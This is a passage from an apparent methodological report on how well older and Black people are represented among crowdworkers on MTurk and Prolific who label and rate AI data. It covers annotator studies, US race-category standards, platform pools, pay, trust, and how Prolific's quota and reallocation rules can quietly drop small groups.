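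The larger models chose more accurate labels, but their words mostly matched people's words less well, and the gaps between groups did not shrink as the models got larger. When a model's labels matched a group's, its rationales did not necessarily match too. This is the paper's most useful finding for dataset builders, because a test that checks only labels would miss the difference.

The age result is weaker than it looks. Three ethnic groups and two review tasks gave six comparisons of old and young, and the older group came out ahead in five. Six tosses of a fair coin give at least five heads 11% of the time. Testing 16 models adds little evidence because the researchers compared them all with the same annotators. Only one person per cell marked each item, so a cell's rationale for a sentence is one person's opinion. The models also predate chatbots, so the result may not apply to current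 models.

### What a group that begins at 38 can show

If the age result is real, it shows that Prolific participants over 37 marked words slightly closer to these models' choices than participants under 36 did. It is very weak evidence about people over 65, because the older cells had no upper age limit and no quota for the oldest people, so participants in their forties could have filled most of the places. If one in twenty older annotators were over 65, the 144 older annotators in the customer-review task would have included about seven people of that age, or two or three from each ethnic group.

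A broad group can also hide a real difference. Suppose people over 65 rate offensive comments 0.4 points higher than everyone else, people aged 38 to 65 rate them the same as younger people, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If a study puts everyone aged 38 and over in an "old" group, and one in twenty of them is over 65, the group's average will be only 0.02 points higher than the younger group's. By the formula given earlier for comparing two groups, a team would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect that. A study of ordinary size would find no effect of age, missing the difference in people over 65.

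A team that wants to know how people over 65 judge a chatbot has to recruit people over 65. The Jakobsen dataset could still help it plan, for instance by providing a younger comparison group on the same texts. But the paper isn't evidence that models match the reasoning of elderly people.

### Two other designs

Abels and colleagues recruited 200 people on Prolific and asked each of them to rate 48 headlines on how likely they were to be real. Half of the headlines were real. In the others, the researchers had swapped the groups, so that "men" became "women" or "African-Americans" became "White Americans". The researchers balanced men and women but did not balance age or ethnicity, and they ended up with 122 white and 78 non-white participants.

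To compare groups, the researchers defined them afterwards, splitting the sample at its median age of 35 and putting everyone who wasn't white into a single "minority" group. On headlines about men and women, women's average accuracy was 0.554 and men's was 0.524. On headlines about age, participants under 35 scored 0.535 and those over 35 scored 0.511. They found no significant difference by ethnicity.

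That last result is hard to interpret. Some headlines contrasted African Americans with white Americans, but the study compared white participants with everyone else. If Black participants did better than white ones on those headlines and Asian participants did worse, the pooled group could show no difference. The largest difference by ethnicity was also small, at 0.013, and the smallest p-value was 0.384. If those belong to the same comparison, the 95% interval reaches about 0.04, so the study can't rule out an ethnic gap as large as the one between men and women.

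The paper is mainly about how to combine many people's judgements, and a lopsided sample does less harm there. The researchers' design was reasonable for that purpose, but it meant they could say little about ethnicity.

Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 people and had 228 annotators judge text written by people and by three chatbots. All the respondents and annotators were Black Americans living in the United States who were familiar with African American English. Requiring familiarity matters because, as the speech evidence showed, Black Americans differ widely in how much they use it. The researchers limited the survey to Black adults partly because four of the paper's five authors don't speak African American English.

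Most respondents wanted chatbots to use mainstream English in formal settings, or wanted to choose for themselves. The annotators rated the chatbots' African American English about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and sometimes more so. The researchers included no other ethnic group, so they can't say whether Black Americans' preferences differ from anyone else's, but their question didn't require that comparison.

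The task determined what race the participants should be, but not what age. Survey respondents were between 25 and 64, with an average age of 34, and 81 of the 104 had attended at least some college. The transcripts came from a collection of interviews with speakers born as early as 1888. On a scale from −2 to 2 for how much a text sounded like something a Black American would say, annotators gave the real interview speech 0.39 and text from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, 1.01. The researchers mention that transcription marks, such as those for laughter, may have made the real speech look awkward. Another possibility is that younger annotators found some older speakers' English unfamiliar. Recruiting a group of people over 65 could have tested that.

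### Cut-offs

The studies described so far start "older" at very different ages: just over 35 for Abels and colleagues, 38 for Jakobsen and colleagues, 50 for one of the speech benchmarks, and over 60 for one group in the POPQUORN ratings. Two papers can therefore report different findings about "older annotators" because they are describing people of different ages.

A median split is the least stable of these rules because the cutoff depends on who happens to sign up. If Abels and colleagues had recruited an older crowd with a median age of 45, a 40-year-old's answers would have counted toward the younger group instead of the older one.

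Even with a fixed age cutoff, the birth years in each group change over time. If a 2023 study counts 38-year-olds as "old", that group includes people born around 1985. A team that repeats the study in 2033 with the same cutoff will also put people born around 1995 in the "old" group. That is fine if people's answers change because they age. If the answers depend on when people grew up, the two studies are comparing different groups under the same name.

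Recording each contributor's year of birth solves some of this, because later researchers can redraw the age boundaries. Researchers can't always publish that information, however. Sandoval and colleagues could report demographics only in aggregate because their university's ethics board required it, whereas Jakobsen and colleagues released demographic information with the annotations. Recording birth years also doesn't help if the dataset lacks people of the relevant ages. A team interested in old age needs separate quotas at the ages that matter, such as 65 to 74 and 75 or over, and should set them before looking at the platform's ready-made quota brackets.

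### People with several identities

Most quotas assume that each person belongs to one group, which is increasingly untrue in the United States. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that 9 million Americans (2.9%) gave two or more races in the 2010 census, and 33.8 million (10.2%) did so in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to changes in how it asked the question and processed the answers, so these choices can affect how many people appear to belong to more than one group.

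Suppose a team has reserved 150 places for Black contributors aged 55 or over, and a woman with one Black and one white parent applies. The team could admit only people who choose "Black" and nothing else, which keeps the groups separate but excludes her and everyone else of mixed background. It could admit anyone who chooses "Black", alone or with other answers. This would include her, but someone who is both Black and Latino could fill two quotas, and the overlap would violate an assumption of the usual formulas for comparing groups. Or the team could ask each person to name a main identity, which keeps the groups separate but forces a choice that some people would make differently on another day.

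For most projects, admitting anyone who chooses "Black" is probably the least bad rule, because it turns nobody away for having a mixed background. The team can let people tick every answer that applies and report its results with and without those who ticked more than one, to show whether the conclusions change. The team should also ask the question itself when the study begins and not rely only on the platform's profile, since the Jakobsen study shows how often the two differ. Some differences will come from false claims made to get into a paid study, but others will come from people giving two true answers, such as a Latino person who also reports being white.

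### The US federal question in 2026

Teams that match quotas to the US population depend on the government's categories, which are in dispute. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the standard that federal agencies follow when they ask about race. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the 1977 version listed four races and treated Hispanic origin as a separate ethnic category. It assigned people of mixed background to whichever category best matched how their community saw them. A 1997 revision made people's own description of themselves the preferred method and put Asians and Pacific Islanders in separate categories.

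OMB (2024) then adopted a larger change, a single question about race and ethnicity with "Hispanic or Latino" as a box alongside "Black" and "White". "Middle Eastern or North African" would become its own category, and agencies would collect more detailed answers by default. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting maps* (2026) says the questions were combined mainly because many Latino people had been choosing "Some other race", which made the statistics imprecise. Some researchers worry that the combined question could blur the difference between race and ethnicity and hide detail in the figures for Afro-Latino people.

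The 2024 standard is still formally in force, but little of the federal system uses it. OMB (2025) confirmed that it remained in effect but postponed deadlines, and agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to comply. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials might not use the new categories. OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans. In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped the new question from the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey, and returned to the 1997 standard, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race and Ethnicity* (2026).

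In September 2026 the US Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. The public had until 2 November to comment. Contreras notes that the bureau could still ask about them in the American Community Survey and use government records, but that it hasn't explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without people's own answers.

The wording of a race and ethnicity question affects who is counted in each group. Under the 1997 standard, a Latino man can tick "Hispanic" on one question and "White" on the next, and he is counted as both. Under the 2024 standard, he might tick only "Hispanic or Latino", and he would no longer be counted as white. A team that asks the new question but takes its population shares from the old one will be matching two different definitions. It is safer to copy the question used for the team's population table, which for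 now is usually the older pair of questions. The federal standard doesn't bind private researchers, so a team can add a "Middle Eastern or North African" box if the task needs one.

### Categories that do not travel

Racial categories come from a country's history, so the same word can describe different people elsewhere. In Britain, "Asian" usually suggests someone with family from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while many Americans think first of China, Korea or Japan. The census form for England and Wales has no box for Latino people, so a British team has no official count on which to base a Latino quota. Black Britons mostly have African or Caribbean family backgrounds, and few of them grew up speaking African American English.

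This may have affected the Jakobsen study. The researchers describe filters for age, ethnicity and participation status, but none for country. A quarter of the annotators said they spoke English less than "very well", which suggests that some lived outside the United States and Britain or had immigrated to them. The cells labelled "Black/African American" could therefore include Black people from several countries, and the Latino cells could include people in Latin America or Spain. Differences in the words they marked might then reflect language or nationality as much as ethnicity. Abels and colleagues recruited across the English-speaking countries, so their "minority" group probably has the same problem.

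Sandoval and colleagues avoided it by requiring participants to live in the United States and to know the variety of English in question. Other teams can do much the same by choosing the country before the categories. A project that needs both American and British contributors could use each country's own census question, set separate quotas for each country, and merge two groups only if it has a reason to think they are alike for the task. For speech data, that reason could be a shared accent or dialect, but not just a shared census category.

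## Who is available on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

A team can only recruit people who have joined the platform. MTurk doesn't seem to have published a full count of its US workers by age and race, and Prolific doesn't seem to publish one now. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who compared the participants in their own studies with the census. Their results depend on the task, the pay and the week, as well as on who is in the pool. Older people are scarce in all of these counts, while the proportion of Black people ranges from about a third to about twice their share of the population.

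### MTurk before it closed

In February 2016, 3,370 US workers answered a survey that Pew posted on MTurk. Hitlin found that 88% of them were under 50, compared with 66% of employed adults, and that 77% were white, compared with 65%. The age gap would have been wider in a comparison with all adults, because employed adults exclude most retired people.

*Recruiting Older Adults Online* (Gautam, Roggina and colleagues, 2018) used far more data, covering over 200,000 workers in the database of CloudResearch, a company that helped researchers recruit on MTurk. People aged 60 or over made up 5.8% of these workers, compared with 29.3% of US adults. CloudResearch had a reason to stress the shortage, since the same page advertises its Prime Panels service, where the share was 25.9%. However, Pew found a similar skew and had no recruitment service to sell.

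The company also estimated that 80,000 to 85,000 workers were active in a given year. If their age distribution matched the database's, fewer than 5,000 were 60 or over, and only some of those would have taken any particular study.

*Demographics of People on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, by Moss and Litman, gives later figures from the same database, which run to 2020 and also appear in a book by the company's researchers. In these figures, men made up only about 30% of workers aged 50 or over, so a team that recruited older workers without a quota for sex would have ended up with mostly women. Moss and Litman describe the racial mix as close to the country's, with African Americans slightly under-represented.

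Academic samples show similar differences. The 984 workers in *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* were on average 19.9 years younger than a national sample, and 79.3% of them were white, compared with 72.1% of the national sample. *Dropout in a Longitudinal Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* reviews earlier research and concludes that such differences persisted.

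The skew appears in AI datasets too. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), crowdworkers, apparently on MTurk, rewrote sentences to change the demographic group of the people in them. Black workers supplied 2.3% of all annotations, and 4.4% of the annotations for which workers gave their race (about 53% of the total). These are shares of annotations, so workers who did more tasks count for more. The workers' average age, weighted the same way, was 38.6.

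### Prolific's moving pool

The number of active participants on Prolific is uncertain. The company claims over 200,000 in one place and more than 300,000 in another, *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes*. Its Audience Checker estimates how many active participants match a set of filters. This is more useful for planning than any published average, but the estimate is only for the current day, and there is no record of past estimates for checking earlier studies.

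Prolific's participant pool can change quickly. According to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026), a blogger with an audience of mostly young women recommended Prolific in July 2021 as a way to make money. The newcomers distorted the pool's demographics. In *We recently went viral on TikTok*, Prolific recommended that researchers admit only people with at least 20 earlier submissions, which would roughly restore the pool as it was in mid-July. It also added a temporary filter for the date a participant joined.

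Findings about "Prolific participants" from spring and autumn 2021 may describe different people. Prolific's waitlist should limit the effect of another surge in sign-ups, but researchers outside the company can't easily check how well it works.

Researchers also narrow the pool with their own filters. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) describes a dataset about how people perceive public figures and social groups. Annotators needed an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 500 approved submissions, a minimum the researchers later raised to 2,000. Most of the education filters also required at least a technical or community college degree. These filters are a reasonable way to get careful work, but the submission minimum excludes anyone who joined recently, so if a platform recruited more older people this year, a dataset like this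 one would not benefit for some time. A degree requirement also excludes a larger share of Black Americans and people over 65, who are less likely than other adults to have a degree.

### The Amazon purchases dataset

The most detailed recent count comes from *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (Berke, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study that asked US adults to download their Amazon purchase histories and then decide whether to share them. Participants needed an Amazon account they had used since at least 2018. A one-minute screening survey paid $0.35. The researchers invited those who were eligible and interested to the main survey, which paid $1.50 whether or not they shared anything.

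The researchers began recruiting on Prolific in November 2022. Too few eligible Americans were available there, so in March 2023 they added CloudResearch, which supplied 4,430 of the 21,892 screening responses. CloudResearch has run both a filtered version of MTurk and a separate pool called Connect. The researchers don't say which they used, so some participants may have been MTurk workers.

Of the 6,325 people who completed the main survey, 10.3% were 55 or over, compared with 38.3% of US adults. More than half were under 35, compared with 29.4% of adults. Black participants made up 7.0% of the sample and 13.6% of the census benchmark.

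About four in five then agreed to share their purchase histories. Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024) published the purchases of 5,027 people in *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*. Only 155 (3.1%) were 65 or over, compared with 22.2% of U.S. adults. Black participants again made up 7.0%, this time against a benchmark of 12.3%.

The benchmark changed because the two papers use different census tables, which count people of mixed race differently. White participants made up 76.3% of the first sample, almost exactly the 75.8% in its census table, and 77.3% of the second, 16 points above the 61.2% in its table. Nearly the same share of white participants therefore looks balanced or badly skewed depending on the table. Black participants are underrepresented by either table, although both papers count only people who ticked "Black" and nothing else,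 and about 5% of participants ticked more than one race.

### Who declined, and when

Refusals to hand over data don't seem to explain why older people were missing. Berke and colleagues found that older people refused more often at only one point, the end of the screening survey, where participants could say that they weren't interested in a study that required logging in to Amazon. About 10% did so. Among the Prolific participants whose demographics the researchers had, the odds of refusing were 1.7 times as high for people aged 65 or over as for people aged 35 to 44. For white men, the researchers' model implies refusal rates of about 17% in the older group and 10% in the younger one.

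The difference in refusal rates explains little of the gap. If people over 65 had refused only as often as those aged 35 to 44, the published dataset would have had about 166 of them instead of 155, raising their share from 3.1% to 3.3%. The rest of the gap already existed when the screening survey opened.

When asked to share their purchases, people aged 55 or over agreed about as often as people aged 35 to 54. Those under 35 agreed less often, so the oldest group's share of the data rose from 10.3% to 10.5%. The older people who worried most about privacy may have left at the screening stage, so this doesn't prove that older people are relaxed about it. Participants aged 55 or over were also more likely than those aged 35 to 54 to object to companies being able to sell such data.

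Too few Black participants entered, but those who did were no more likely than white participants to refuse at screening or when asked to share.

These figures also give a rough idea of how many older Black people a team could have reached. If 7% of the participants aged 55 or over were Black, the same share as in the whole sample, then about 46 of the 6,325 were older Black people, or one in 140. The researchers had collected roughly 17,500 screening responses on Prolific, and the same proportion of those is about 125 people. The team from the earlier example wanted 150 Black contributors aged 55 or over, so it would have fallen short even if all 125 had agreed to take part. The estimate is crude because the true share could be higher or lower than 7%, some people on Prolific lacked an old enough Amazon account, and the pool has probably grown since. But it shows why a team should look at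 the Audience Checker before it promises a number.

### Samples with plenty of Black contributors

Some samples have no shortage of Black people. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025) recruited 85 people on Prolific in December 2023 to judge whether software that helps surgeons decide on kidney offers treats patients fairly. They describe no quotas. Of the 83 people they kept, 19% were Black, compared with 12% in the census, but only 6% were over 60, compared with 22% in the census.

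*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an early chatbot model, reports that 27% of the 116 people in the United States who rated the model's answers for safety were Black, and 4% were 65 or over. A different group wrote conversations for the project, and 13% of them were Black. The researchers describe the workforce as skewed towards people aged 25 to 34, which they say they expected given how they recruited, but they don't name the platform.

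The table compares the counts, with the benchmark in brackets. For *LaMDA* and *Perturbation Augmentation*, the benchmarks are the census shares from the published Amazon dataset.

| Source | Year | Platform | Older people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitlin | 2016 | MTurk | 12% aged 50+ (34% of employed adults) | No figure here; 77% were white (65%) |
| Gautam and colleagues | 2018 | MTurk | 5.8% aged 60+ (29.3%) | No figure |
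| *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* | Published 2022 | Apparently MTurk | Average age 38.6 | 4.4% of annotations with a stated race (12.3%) |
| *LaMDA*, safety raters | Published 2022 | Not named | 4% aged 65+ (22.2%) | 27% (12.3%) |
| Berke and colleagues | 2022–23 | Prolific and CloudResearch | 10.3% aged 55+ (38.3%) | 7.0% (13.6%) |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 2023 | Prolific | 6% aged over 60 (22%) | 19% (12%) |

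The rows use different age cut-offs, so each percentage for older people should be compared only with the benchmark in its own row. In every row with a benchmark, the percentage of older people is between about a fifth and a third of the benchmark figure.

### Why the Black shortfall varies

Small samples account for some of the variation. In the kidney study, 19% of 83 people is 16 people. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure for people who would have taken that study could be anywhere from about 11% to 27%. The result is therefore compatible with a pool that matches the population.

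Chance doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies, though. If the people taking the kidney study had come from a pool that was 7% Black, as in the Amazon study, the probability of getting 16 or more Black participants out of 83 would have been less than one in a thousand. The kidney study may have attracted more Black participants because it was about whether a tool was fair to Black patients. The Amazon study required an account in regular use since 2018, which might have reduced its share of Black participants. Neither team tested these explanations.

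The racial mix of workers also seems to depend heavily on where they are recruited. In *LaMDA*, 13% of one group of workers were Black, compared with 27% of another group on the same project. A company that recruits from several places can end up with very different racial mixes without intending to. Studies are also harder to compare because some count people and others count annotations, and they classify people of mixed race differently.

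The shortage of people over 60 is so large that the choice of census table hardly affects it. It also appears in the samples with the most Black contributors. LaMDA's safety raters had twice the Black share of the population but less than a fifth of its share of people aged 65 or over. If something general about online work, such as low pay, caused the shortages of both older and Black contributors, the two should rise and fall together. They don't, which suggests that whatever keeps older people out affects nearly every pool, while the number of Black contributors depends more on where and how a team recruits.

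A team therefore can't assume a shortfall of Black participants of any particular size, and should count them instead. It can assume that older people will be scarce unless it makes an effort to recruit them, and that the scarcity grows with age. In the spring and early summer of 2021, Cohen and colleagues set out to recruit evenly across the adult lifespan on three crowdsourcing sites and three online panels, whose operators invite people they have already signed up. The crowdsourcing sites (MTurk, a version of it filtered by CloudResearch, and Prolific) supplied three people aged 80 or over in total, while the panels supplied 94. The comparison somewhat favours the panels, because the researchers could request a separate group of people over 80 only there. But they also requested 40 people aged 71 or over on the filtered version of MTurk, and had to lower the age limit to 65 to fill the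 last 15 places. As the speech evidence showed, people over 80 are among those for whom a recogniser most needs testing.

### Whether older participants resemble their age group

A shortage of older people on a platform would matter less if the few there were typical of their age group, because a team could recruit enough of them by waiting a little longer.

Turner and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 people aged 65 or over on each of MTurk and Prolific for *Recruiting older adult participants through crowdsourcing platforms*. The two groups had similar demographics, use of technology and reasons for taking part, which were mainly interest in the topic and payment. Recruitment was quick and cheap on both platforms, and more efficient on Prolific. But Turner and colleagues concluded that the pool was limited to older adults who were generally healthy, well educated and active users of technology.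 Because the older participants on the two platforms were so similar, a team gains little variety by using both.

Ogletree and Katz (2021), in *How Do Older Adults Recruited Using MTurk Differ*, compared older MTurk workers with participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running University of Michigan survey that samples older Americans at random from the national population. The two groups differed substantially on measures of health and cognition, especially verbal fluency (roughly, how many words a person can produce quickly) and reasoning by analogy, where the MTurk workers did better. Ogletree and Katz warn against generalising from older people recruited this way.

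Other researchers have reached more reassuring conclusions. In *Age-Related Slowing in Online Samples*, Bui, Myerson and Hale ran three experiments on MTurk and reproduced several standard findings about ageing, including that older workers improved more with practice than younger ones but remained slower, and that people slowed more with age on visual and spatial tasks than on verbal ones. Cohen and colleagues tested 1,758 people across their six platforms. On all six, older people knew more words and worked more slowly on a test of matching symbols to digits. They were also more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, as earlier research would predict. Memory declined with age on every platform except the two versions of MTurk.

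The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Ogletree and Katz compared older people online with older people in general, while the other two studies compared older and younger people on the same platforms. Suppose a typical 70-year-old scores 40 on some test and a typical 30-year-old scores 60. If a platform attracts people who score 10 points above their peers at every age, its 70-year-olds will average 50 and its 30-year-olds 70. The gap is still 20 points, so a researcher studying the effect of ageing would get the right answer. But a researcher who wanted to know whether 70-year-olds can follow a set of instructions would overestimate their ability.

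Cohen and colleagues compared their participants with outside data, but the outside data for the cognitive tests came from unpaid volunteers on a website. These volunteers had also chosen to take tests online, so the comparison can't measure how either group differs from people who would never do so.

On MTurk, older people did markedly better than younger people on a test of sustained attention. This pattern did not appear on Prolific or on the filtered version of MTurk, which drew on the same workers but removed those with poor records. The gap is therefore more likely to reflect many careless younger workers on the unfiltered site than unusually sharp older ones. A team that compares age groups without checking attention could mistake carelessness among younger workers for a strength of older ones.

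For AI data, this evidence supports using older participants, with some caution, to study differences between age groups on a platform. It gives little support for treating them as a sample of older Americans. A chatbot that 97 healthy, educated and technically confident 70-year-olds find easy to use may still confuse many others their age. These studies also measured cognition, health and personality, not how people rate offensive comments or speak to a machine. They provide little information about older Black participants, who would be a small fraction of samples this size. Researchers can recruit such participants deliberately. *Understanding the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on U.S. older adults* used both platforms to recruit 501 people aged 60 or over and matched the sample's racial makeup to the census, but it required participants to have finished high school, which again narrows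 the group.

### Internet use

The simplest explanation for the lack of older people is that many aren't online. Gautam and colleagues cite a figure of 67% for internet use among older Americans in 2017, and that share was rising.

If only 67% of people aged 65 or over were online when the Amazon study took place, and every younger adult was, the older group would have made up about 16% of adults online, compared with 22.2% of all adults. They made up 3.1% of the dataset. Lack of internet access would therefore account for about a third of the gap at most, and probably less, since more older people had gone online by 2022. Most of the missing people could have taken part but either didn't know about the platforms or didn't want to join. This is only an estimate, but the conclusion would hold even if the 67% were some way off.

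People who use the internet only on a phone may also be excluded. Cohen and colleagues admitted only people with a desktop or laptop computer, a common requirement for timed tests. Teams that collect speech or ratings can often do without this requirement.

### How platforms find people

When Prolific started in 2014, it recruited participants through social media, flyers on university campuses and a paid referral scheme that ended in March 2019. It now relies mainly on word of mouth, sharing on social media and outreach. These methods have probably recruited few 70-year-olds, because students refer other students and older people use social media less. Telukunta and colleagues attribute the difficulty of recruiting older people to this lower use of social media.

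None of the studies here tested whether advertising to older people brings more of them into the pool. The closest evidence is the 2021 surge, when a single recommendation to young women distorted the pool. The surge was accidental and has no comparison group, but it is good evidence that a pool's make-up depends on who hears about the platform. Since young women filled the pool within a month, a platform could presumably recruit more retired people if it tried.

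Word of mouth may also help explain why Black participation varies. It spreads through friends and relatives, so a pool that starts with few Black members will tend to gain few, while a contractor with good connections in one city could end up with many. This too is a guess, though it fits the figures.

### Pay

In Pew's survey of MTurk workers, almost three-quarters of those aged 50 or over reported making less than $5 an hour, compared with about half of younger workers. This may be partly because workers are paid by the task, so those who work more slowly earn less per hour. Bui and colleagues found in experiments that older people work more slowly. A team can partly make up for this by setting the reward according to how long older participants take in a trial run.

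Pay is one of the few causes that researchers have tested directly. Ogletree and Katz offered older MTurk workers different amounts, and recruitment at the lowest rate took 138 to 485 hours (about 6 to 20 days) longer. So low pay slows recruitment among older people who already have an account, but the experiment couldn't test whether higher pay would persuade others to open one.

Prolific provides weak evidence that higher pay alone wouldn't attract more older workers. The platform sets a minimum of $8 an hour, and the kidney study paid $11.58, more than most MTurk workers earned in 2016. People over 60 made up 6% of that study, about the same as the 5.8% aged 60 or over in CloudResearch's MTurk database. The study had 83 participants, so this comparison can only rule out a large effect.

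### Trust

People may also stay away because they don't trust researchers with their information. In the best test of this, the Amazon study, Berke and colleagues randomly chose some participants to see every row of their own data before deciding whether to share it, while others saw only the column headings. Seeing the data raised the odds of sharing by about 45%. Among those who saw only the headings, a $0.50 bonus raised the share who agreed from 76% to 83%. The researchers found no sign that bonuses worked differently for people on lower incomes. They did not publish the same check for age or race, so it isn't known whether showing people their data does more to persuade older people than others.

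Distrust could explain why older participants were more reluctant to log in to Amazon, but it fits the Black participants less well. They refused no more often than white participants, and they were more likely to accept companies selling consumer data and the Census Bureau using it. A team would need better evidence than this to attribute its own shortage of Black contributors to distrust of research, especially if it hasn't looked at where it advertised.

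But everyone in the experiment had already joined a platform and answered a stranger's questions for money, which the least trusting people would have been the least likely to do. To measure how many such people there are, researchers would have to invite randomly chosen people to join a platform, vary the description of how it uses their data, and count how many accept.

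## How quotas are filled and which requirement is dropped first

Once a team knows roughly who is on a platform, it has to decide how many people to recruit from each group. With Prolific's representative sample, the researcher chooses a sample size, and Prolific sets the quotas and recruits people. If some quotas go unfilled, the researcher can loosen the rules, but this reduces some groups' representation much more than others'.

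### Fifty cells

For its standard sample, Prolific sorts people by age (18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, and 55 or over), sex (male or female) and ethnicity (white, mixed, Asian, Black or other), which makes 50 cells. The ethnic categories follow the advice of the UK's Office for National Statistics. Prolific uses them for the US as well, so it has no quota for Hispanic people, who make up about 19% of US adults. It also doesn't divide the oldest bracket further, so a 56-year-old and an 86-year-old count toward the same quotas.

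Prolific first gives every cell one place. It then distributes the rest in proportion to each cell's share of the population and rounds the results. In the smallest sample it allows, 300 people, the first step uses 50 places and the second distributes 250. If Black people aged 55 or over are 4.4% of US adults, which rounds to the 4% used earlier, their two cells, one for each sex, get two places in the first step and 11 in the second, or 13 in all.

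The guaranteed places make a small sample differ from the census even when every cell is filled. Each ethnic group has ten cells and so starts with ten places. If white people are 61.2% of adults, as in the census table behind the published Amazon dataset, they get 10 + 0.612 × 250 = 163 of the 300 places, or 54%. *GLEaN* (2026), a study of how to show the public the biases of image generators, recruited a representative US sample on Prolific, and 160 of the 291 people it analysed (55%) were white. The study also balanced its sample on political affiliation, so its cells may have been different. In a sample of 3,000, the same rule would make the white share 60.5%, close to the census figure. With a sample of 300, a team that wants a national average should weight its results.

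Participants take places in a Prolific representative sample first come, first served, as in its other studies. Researchers can block particular people or anyone who took part in their earlier studies, but they can't add other prescreening, so they can't order a representative sample of people over 65. A team that wanted 150 Black contributors aged 55 or over would have to recruit about 3,400 people this way, even if every place went to someone in the intended demographic group.

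### Places still open after 48 hours

Prolific expects a representative sample to take two to four days to fill and reports that most are at least 90% full after 48 hours. A sample of 300 could still have 30 open places at that point. The researcher may then "reallocate" them, but this can't be undone.

Reallocation removes the age limit from every open place. In Prolific's example, two places for Asian women aged 28 to 37 become available to Asian women of any age. The sex and ethnicity requirements mostly stay, but Prolific may give some places to another sex or ethnic group if that keeps the whole sample closer to the population.

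The places still open after two days will often be those for older people. Suppose they include all 13 places for older Black participants. After reallocation, any Black adult of the right sex can take one, and younger people will probably fill them because there are more of them. If they fill all 13, the finished sample has no older Black participants. It still has about 41 Black participants, as planned, and 92 people aged 55 or over instead of about 105 (31% instead of 35%), so someone checking only the totals for race and age would probably not notice the gap.

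The cells for older Asian, mixed and "other" participants are even smaller and can disappear in the same way. A sample of this size has roughly 70 places for older white people, so if younger people took 13 of those, more than 50 older white participants would remain.

CloudResearch's Connect platform has a different rule. In the example in CloudResearch's *Participant Targeting*, which sets quotas for gender, race and age, a researcher who relaxes the quotas admits anyone who matches two of the three. A study that needs older Black women could then admit an older white woman or a younger Black woman. The example also sets a separate quota for each characteristic, with no cells for combinations of them. Even before the quotas are relaxed, a sample of 300 could therefore fill its quotas for Black people and for older people exactly without including one older Black person. CloudResearch is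 careful to say that its census-matched samples are not "representative".

Dropping age first makes sense for recordings meant to test a speech recogniser on Black Americans, because race usually affects error rates more than age does. It is the wrong order for a study of whether older people can follow a chatbot's instructions, since age is the reason for the study. Prolific applies the same rule to both, so a team whose study depends on age should decide before launch not to reallocate.

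### The accuracy score

Prolific suggests judging the finished sample with this formula:

sample accuracy = (requirements met ÷ requirements possible) × 100

Each participant has three requirements: age, sex and ethnicity. In Prolific's example of 1,000 people, 900 meet all three, 80 meet two and 20 meet one. Together they meet 2,700 + 160 + 20 = 2,880 of 3,000 requirements, or 96%.

A sample of 300 has 900 requirements, three per participant. If younger Black participants take all 13 places meant for older Black participants, each misses only the age requirement. The sample then meets 887 of the 900 requirements, or 98.6%, which is above the 95% that Prolific says most reallocated samples reach. The sample could miss 45 age requirements and still score 95%.

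The formula gives every mismatch the same weight, so 13 mismatches produce a score of 98.6% wherever they occur. They would do almost no harm spread across large cells, but 13 in the same small group can remove that group from the sample. Researchers can export participants' demographic data from Prolific and easily count how many of each cell's places went to people who belonged there. In this example, none of the 13 places for older Black participants went to people in that group.

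A sample meant to be representative by age can still include far too few older people. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes an MIT experiment on whether people believe AI-written search results. The experiment recruited 4,927 people on Prolific in March and April 2024, in a sample meant to be representative by age, gender and ethnicity. People aged 65 or over made up 8.9% of the sample but 22.0% of US adults, while Black people made up 13.4% of the sample and 14.2% of adults. According to the paper, the platform had difficulty filling less common groups at that sample size.

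People aged 55 or over made up 23.5% of the sample but 38.5% of the population, so the sample was about 740 older people short. If each person recruited in their place missed only the age requirement, the sample would have met about 95% of its requirements. A sample can therefore meet Prolific's usual standard while missing nearly two-fifths of the older people it should include.

The shortage was also worse among the oldest people in the bracket. Only 38% of participants aged 55 or over were at least 65, compared with 57% in the population. Reallocation can't explain this gap, because Prolific had no separate quota for people over 65.

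### Adding characteristics

Prolific offers four types of US sample, each with five age brackets and two sexes. The table lists the current limits, which Prolific says may change.

| Type of US sample | Added characteristics | Cells | Largest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Party (3) | 30 | 8,000 |
| Regional | Region (4) | 40 | 3,500 |
| Standard | Ethnicity (5) | 50 | 4,500 |
| Political and ethnicity | Party (3), ethnicity (5) | 150, if all are combined | 1,200 |

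The cell that runs out of people first limits the size of the whole sample. The number of cells doesn't determine the maximum by itself, since the regional sample has fewer cells than the standard one but a lower limit. If *A* people are available in a cell and *p* is the cell's share of the population, the cell can support a sample of at most about *A* / *p*. A cell with 2.2% of the population and 99 available people limits the whole sample to 4,500, however many young white women are available. Prolific doesn't explain how it sets its limits, but something like this must constrain them.

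Adding ethnicity to the political sample cuts the maximum sample size from 8,000 to 1,200. Each party's supporters must then include enough older Black, Asian and mixed-race people. Some of these combinations of party, age and ethnicity are rare in the country and rarer on Prolific, which would explain the drop.

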